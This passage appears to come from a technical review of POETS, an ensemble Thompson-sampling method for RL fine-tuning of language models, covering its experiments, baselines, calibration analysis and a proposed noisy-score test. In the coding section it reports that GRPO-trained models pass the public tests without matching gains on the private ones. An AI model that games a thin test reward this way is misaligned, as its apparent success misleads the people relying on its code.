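The most direct test uses the quantum circuit task from the ToSFiT experiments, with Qwen3-8B and seven qubits. The model starts with very low entropy, so it writes nearly the same program each time. Menet and colleagues trained it with GRPO and with POETS, varying the entropy coefficient α and, separately, the KL coefficient β. They were looking for a wide search at the start that later converges on the best circuits. POETS followed this pattern, but GRPO did not at any of the tested coefficients.

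In the default runs, both methods used α = 0.02 and β = 0.001. GRPO's best reward so far averaged 10.11 after 250 evaluations and 10.31 after 8,000. Over the same range, the POETS average rose from 10.31 to 11.52. Part of the gap may come from the replay buffer of four batches, which the comparison lists only for POETS.

The ablation covers one task and one model, and the results appear only as curves. The coefficients also stay fixed within each run. Lowering α from a high starting value during training would almost automatically make GRPO search widely at first and narrowly later, although the early search would still be undirected. The experiment therefore supports the claim about fixed coefficients, but a good schedule could still close much of the gap on this task.

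The ToSFiT experiments of Menet and colleagues test the same idea more cleanly, because they compared the entropy bonus and the uncertainty-weighted bonus using the same reward model. The POETS ablation adds a version without a separate reward model.

### Protein and molecule search

The protein task also comes from the ToSFiT experiments, and ProtGPT2 proposes 16 sequences per round. The next table gives the best reward found so far. EvoSearch, one of the comparison methods, uses a general language model to combine and mutate two earlier candidates. The evolution strategy makes random changes to amino acids without a language model.

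| Method | Model | 500 evaluations | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETS, newest batch only | ProtGPT2, 0.7 billion parameters | 38.5 | 67.5 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| POETS, last four batches | ProtGPT2, 0.7 billion parameters | 70.4 | 80.4 | 86.0 | 92.1 |
| EvoSearch | Qwen3-8B | −3.9 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| EvoSearch | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion parameters | 7.5 | 35.8 | 68.8 | 95.8 |
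| Evolution strategy | None | 7.6 | 25.4 | 47.7 | 72.3 |

Replay roughly halved the number of evaluations that POETS needed in the early rounds, and raised the time per round only from 7 to 8 seconds. Its lasting benefit is less certain, because by 4,000 evaluations POETS with and without replay differed by 9.8 points, with standard errors of almost 5 each. EvoSearch with the largest model finished slightly ahead of POETS, but within the margin of error, and took 125 seconds per round. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the search method from that of the model's training, since ProtGPT2 was trained on protein sequences and the other two models are general-purpose.

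The comparison with GRPO is fairer because both methods train ProtGPT2. Menet and colleagues tuned the learning rates for GRPO and used the same ones for POETS. Without replay, GRPO did worse than POETS. Adding replay did not help GRPO, because it overfit to its early candidates and stopped finding better ones. Replay did help POETS, presumably because its ensemble members overfit in different ways.

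Menet and colleagues also searched for molecules that bind to three drug targets, using a small model with 47 million parameters. The reward multiplies predicted binding by measures of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, so a molecule that does badly on any one of these gets a reward near zero. POETS and GRPO both trained only the output layer and replayed the last 16 batches. POETS found better molecules and was less sensitive to the learning rate. GRPO converged too early at every learning rate fast enough to be practical.

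### What keeps the members apart

To follow the disagreement among $n$ members, Menet and colleagues compute the normalised Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n \log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{avg}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average of the members' policies. It is 0 when all members are identical and 1 when no two of them ever give the same answer. In protein search, it rose quickly from zero, stayed high during the search and fell as the members converged on the same sequences.

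In the best runs, the divergence reached nearly 1 within the first 5% of training and then declined slowly. Menet and colleagues therefore use the divergence curve from early training to choose the branches' learning rate, which they vary between 10 and 100 times the trunk's rate.

The divergence can be high even when the ensemble members nearly agree about rewards. Suppose each of 16 members writes answers of 100 tokens, and every token is 5% more likely under the member that wrote it than under the others. The whole answer is then about 130 times more likely under that member, and the divergence is 0.96. At β = 0.001, the coefficient in the mathematics experiments, this ratio corresponds to a difference in implicit reward of only 0.005, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1. A high divergence shows that the members write different answers, which matters for exploration, but it is a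 poor measure of how uncertain the ensemble is about the value of those answers.

Three further ablations examined the source of the disagreement:

- **Bootstrapping.** The researchers replaced each Poisson weight $w$ with $\lambda w + 1 - \lambda$, so that λ = 1 is the full method and λ = 0 gives every member the same data. Disagreement depended strongly on the Poisson weights, unlike in the Atari experiments of Osband and colleagues, where random initialisation had been enough.
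- **Rank of the branches.** Raising the rank from 16 to 256 increased disagreement. Ranks of 128 and 256 gave the best training curves.
- **Number of members.** Larger ensembles did better, but the improvement vanished above eight members. This is plausible for a choice like the one between A and B, where B has been tried twice. The chance that none of eight ideal members prefers B is about 3%.

### Mathematics and code

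The mathematics experiments use problems from AIME, an American competition, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B trains for 20 passes over the 30 problems from 2026 and is tested on the same problems. In the other, it trains for about one pass over the problems from 1983 to 2024 and is tested on the held-out 2026 problems.

GRPO did worst when it was trained repeatedly on the same problems, either through many passes or through replay. POETS kept improving in these conditions. Where the training and test problems were the same, GRPO had converged on poor answers to problems it was still being trained on, so poor generalisation cannot explain the failure.

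This experiment does not isolate the effect of the ensemble. POETS had fast-learning branches in its output layer, and the researchers tuned the branches' learning rate. GRPO had no fast-learning weights. Some of the improvement could therefore come from faster learning in part of the network, which a single branch might also provide.

The coding experiment removes this difference. Its 175 problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. GRPO gets one branch with the same rank as each POETS branch, the same two learning rates and a replay buffer of the same size. POETS still differs in having 16 branches, each with its own Poisson weights. Menet and colleagues present this as isolating the effect of bootstrapping, but it tests bootstrapping and the ensemble together.

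The training reward is the share of public tests that a program passes, and each problem has only 2.65 public tests on average. The programs are then checked on about 37 private tests per problem. GRPO improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones, while POETS improved on both.

The result favours the ensemble, but the fast branch appears to harm GRPO, so an ordinary GRPO policy without one might have come closer to POETS. The better private scores probably come from the members making different mistakes, which would keep any single shortcut from dominating the shared data, much as averaging over bootstrapped models reduces overfitting in ordinary prediction. Thompson sampling is a less obvious explanation because POETS receives only the public-test reward, so its uncertainty estimates concern only that reward. Nothing in that reward would steer even a perfect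 Thompson sampler away from a program that passes the public tests and fails the private ones.

The researchers disabled the model's extended reasoning mode in all of these runs and limited answers to about 2,000 tokens or fewer. The project still used 145,000 GPU hours in total, and they estimate that extended reasoning would have needed at least ten times as many. It is still unknown whether the benefit carries over to models that reason at length.

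### How well disagreement tracks error

If the ensemble's variance measures epistemic uncertainty, it should be larger where the ensemble's mean is further from the truth. Menet and colleagues tested this on the molecule search by comparing the variance of the members' implicit rewards for each molecule, measured relative to the group average, with the squared error of the ensemble's mean. The correlations were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 for the three targets.

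The main text of the paper calls this "near-perfect", which would be a strange description of 0.5 if the highest possible value were 1. But even a perfect ensemble could not reach 1. Suppose its variance $V$ is exactly right for every molecule, so that the error is $E = \sqrt{V}\,Z$, where $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The squared error then equals $V$ on average, but a single squared error is often far above or below it. Since $Z^4$ has a mean of 3, the variance of $E^2$ is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[V]^2$, and the correlation is

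$$\rho(V, E^2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[V]^2/\mathrm{Var}(V)}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.577.$$

The reported correlations of 0.47 to 0.50 are 81% to 87% of this ceiling. The correlation that a perfectly calibrated ensemble would produce depends on how much the variances differ between molecules. It is 0.45 if the standard deviation of the variances equals their mean, and 0.53 if it is twice their mean. A perfectly calibrated ensemble would produce the reported values if the standard deviation were 1.1 to 1.4 times the mean.

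So the ensemble's variances rank its errors well. But correlation does not test whether the variances are the right size, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves it unchanged. Thompson sampling depends on their size. In the two-answer example with normal beliefs, it chooses B 33% of the time after two trials. If all the variances were 100 times too small, it would almost never choose B.

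The molecule search was also the most favourable setting for calibration. It used 64 members, full-rank branches, a frozen trunk and β = 0.1, whereas most other experiments used 16 members, a trainable trunk and a far smaller β. In protein search, with β = 0.0001, a 10-point difference between two proteins corresponds to a change of 100,000 in their log odds, so the implicit rewards there must be far from the real ones. The members may still disagree most where epistemic uncertainty is highest, but the calibration result for molecules is weak evidence that they do.

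### Where other methods do better

On quantum circuits, two classical evolutionary methods overtook every method based on a language model.

| Method | 250 evaluations | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 9.57 | 10.65 | 11.54 | 12.93 |
| Genetic algorithm | 9.56 | 10.32 | 11.12 | 12.92 |
| ToSFiT | 10.34 | 10.81 | 11.04 | 11.58 |
| POETS, last four batches | 10.31 | 10.77 | 11.15 | 11.52 |
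| EvoSearch | 10.86 | 11.00 | 11.07 | 11.37 |
| GRPO | 10.11 | 10.11 | 10.16 | 10.31 |

The classical methods add, remove and replace quantum gates directly, so they never produce invalid code, and each new candidate takes almost no computing time. They are behind at first because they start from an empty circuit, while the language models can produce reasonable circuits from the start. The evolution strategy passed POETS between 1,000 and 2,000 evaluations. Someone has to design suitable mutations for each new task, which POETS does not require, but the effort was clearly worthwhile on this one. ToSFiT, using features that made the reward exactly linear, also finished slightly ahead of POETS.

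POETS also relied on an entropy bonus on this task, so the ensemble complemented the bonus here rather than replacing it. All ensemble members start as copies of the reference policy. If that policy writes the same program nearly every time, the scores contain little variation for the Poisson weights to amplify.

The bin-packing task is to write a short program that assigns arriving items to bins as efficiently as possible. The score is the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. Each method was trained on streams of 5,000 items and tested on streams of 10,000. The right-hand columns show the score of the best program across 25 runs.

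| Method | One run, 5,000 items | One run, 10,000 items | Best of 25, 5,000 items | Best of 25, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSearch | 0.85% | 0.61% | 0.64% | 0.41% |
| GRPO | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.76% | 0.56% |
| POETS | 1.02% | 0.71% | 0.83% | 0.44% |

EvoSearch led in every column. GRPO beat POETS on the training task when the researchers combined all runs, but POETS beat GRPO on the longer streams, and Menet and colleagues emphasise this better transfer. The training task and the longer streams draw item sizes from the same distribution, so this is a mild test of transfer, and GRPO's average of 1.01% for single runs has a standard error of 0.19 points. The comparison with a single GRPO run was also not controlled, because GRPO trained the main output layer while POETS trained only its branches.

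### Later work on ensembles and exploration

No independent replication of these results appears to have been published. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) cite POETS among several proposals for exploration. They write that no established mechanism has yet emerged, partly because researchers have tested the proposals in such different settings. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on POETS, but its experiments do not include the method.

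Their own method preserves variety without estimating uncertainty. It trains for pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, and they prove that the optimum is the ordinary regularised optimum with a different KL coefficient for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With $k = 4$, the coefficient is 250 times β for a prompt with a success rate of 90%, and about a third of β for one with a success rate of 10%. The policy therefore changes little on easy prompts and more on hard ones. On AIME 2026, training with $k$ above 1 usually gave up some accuracy on a single attempt and did better when the model had many attempts. All answers to a prompt still share one coefficient, so the method cannot favour an untested answer over a well-tested one with the same score.

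Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, separately developed an ensemble method, UG-TTT, which trains five low-rank adapters on a frozen Qwen3-8B while it searches for solutions to a single mathematical problem. It adds a bonus to answers containing tokens on which the adapters disagree, rather than using Thompson sampling. At each token, the disagreement is the entropy of the adapters' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. With two adapters, it is 0.69 nats if each assigns all its probability to a different token, and zero if both assign probability one half to each of the two tokens. The entropy of the average prediction is the same in both cases.

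UG-TTT found a better solution than its single-adapter baseline on three of four problems. When packing 26 circles into a square, it raised the best sum of radii from 2.6302 to 2.6359. This matches the best result of the earlier method that UG-TTT builds on, but UG-TTT used 384 attempts instead of 25,600. The evidence is thin because the researchers used only one random seed per problem. They also turned off an early-stopping rule on the two problems where it had lowered the reward.

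The ablation by Riaz and colleagues is more informative for POETS. Their five adapters all train on the same answers with the same weights, and without an extra term in the loss they became nearly identical within two or three passes. Mean disagreement was then about 0.000007, compared with 0.022 in the full method, and the best packing was no better than the baseline's. This agrees with the finding that POETS needs bootstrapping. Instead of bootstrapping, Riaz and colleagues use the extra term to reward adapters for responding to different features of the input. This reward does not weaken as data accumulate, so some of the remaining disagreement comes from the loss function and not from missing evidence.

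### The missing test with noisy scores

The POETS searches, like the ToSFiT searches, have no observation noise, and the mathematics and coding checks are deterministic. An answer's first score therefore gives its exact value, and all remaining uncertainty is epistemic. These experiments can show that POETS explores better than GRPO, but not that it distinguishes epistemic uncertainty from noise. Riaz and colleagues also use exact checkers and say they would need to recalibrate their bonus for noisy ones.

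POETS might not pass such a test without modification. A bootstrapped ensemble has the right spread when each member fits all the data so far, because each new score then has less effect. POETS keeps at most the last few batches and takes gradient steps, so if the learning rate stays constant, new scores continue to move the members by the same fraction.

In a simplified model of the effect, answer B scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each member starts with an estimate of 0.5. After each score, the member moves its estimate towards that score by a tenth of the difference, multiplied by the member's Poisson weight.

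| Scores of B | Trials | Standard deviation of a correct belief | Typical disagreement among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 at random | 2 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| Always 0.5, known to be free of noise | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The correct uncertainty falls as trials accumulate, but the members' disagreement rises and then levels off at a value that depends on the noise and the step size. Without noise, the members agree completely, so an experiment with exact scores would not show this problem. A real network with a shared trunk and an adaptive optimiser may behave differently, so this needs to be tested on one.

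A suitable experiment would vary the amount of data and the amount of noise independently. It could use a prompt with 40 short answers that all have the same true mean reward. Half would always receive that score, and half would receive 0 or 1 at random. Within each half, the training data would contain 2 scores for each of ten answers and 1,000 scores for each of the other ten. The experiment would measure how much the members disagree about implicit rewards in each of the four groups. If the disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, it should be largest for the noisy answers with 2 scores, and almost as small for the noisy answers with 1,000 scores as for the constant ones. With so few answers, exact Thompson sampling is feasible and would give the correct values for comparison. A second run with a falling learning rate would show whether the constant step size causes any departure from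 this pattern.

One could apply the same idea to protein search by adding noise to the scores of every sequence with an odd number of amino acids, a property unrelated to stability, and using exact scores for the final evaluation. A learner that separates the two kinds of uncertainty would test the odd-length sequences somewhat more often at first, because each score is less informative, and then lose this preference. If POETS still favoured them after thousands of evaluations, its disagreement would be measuring noise.
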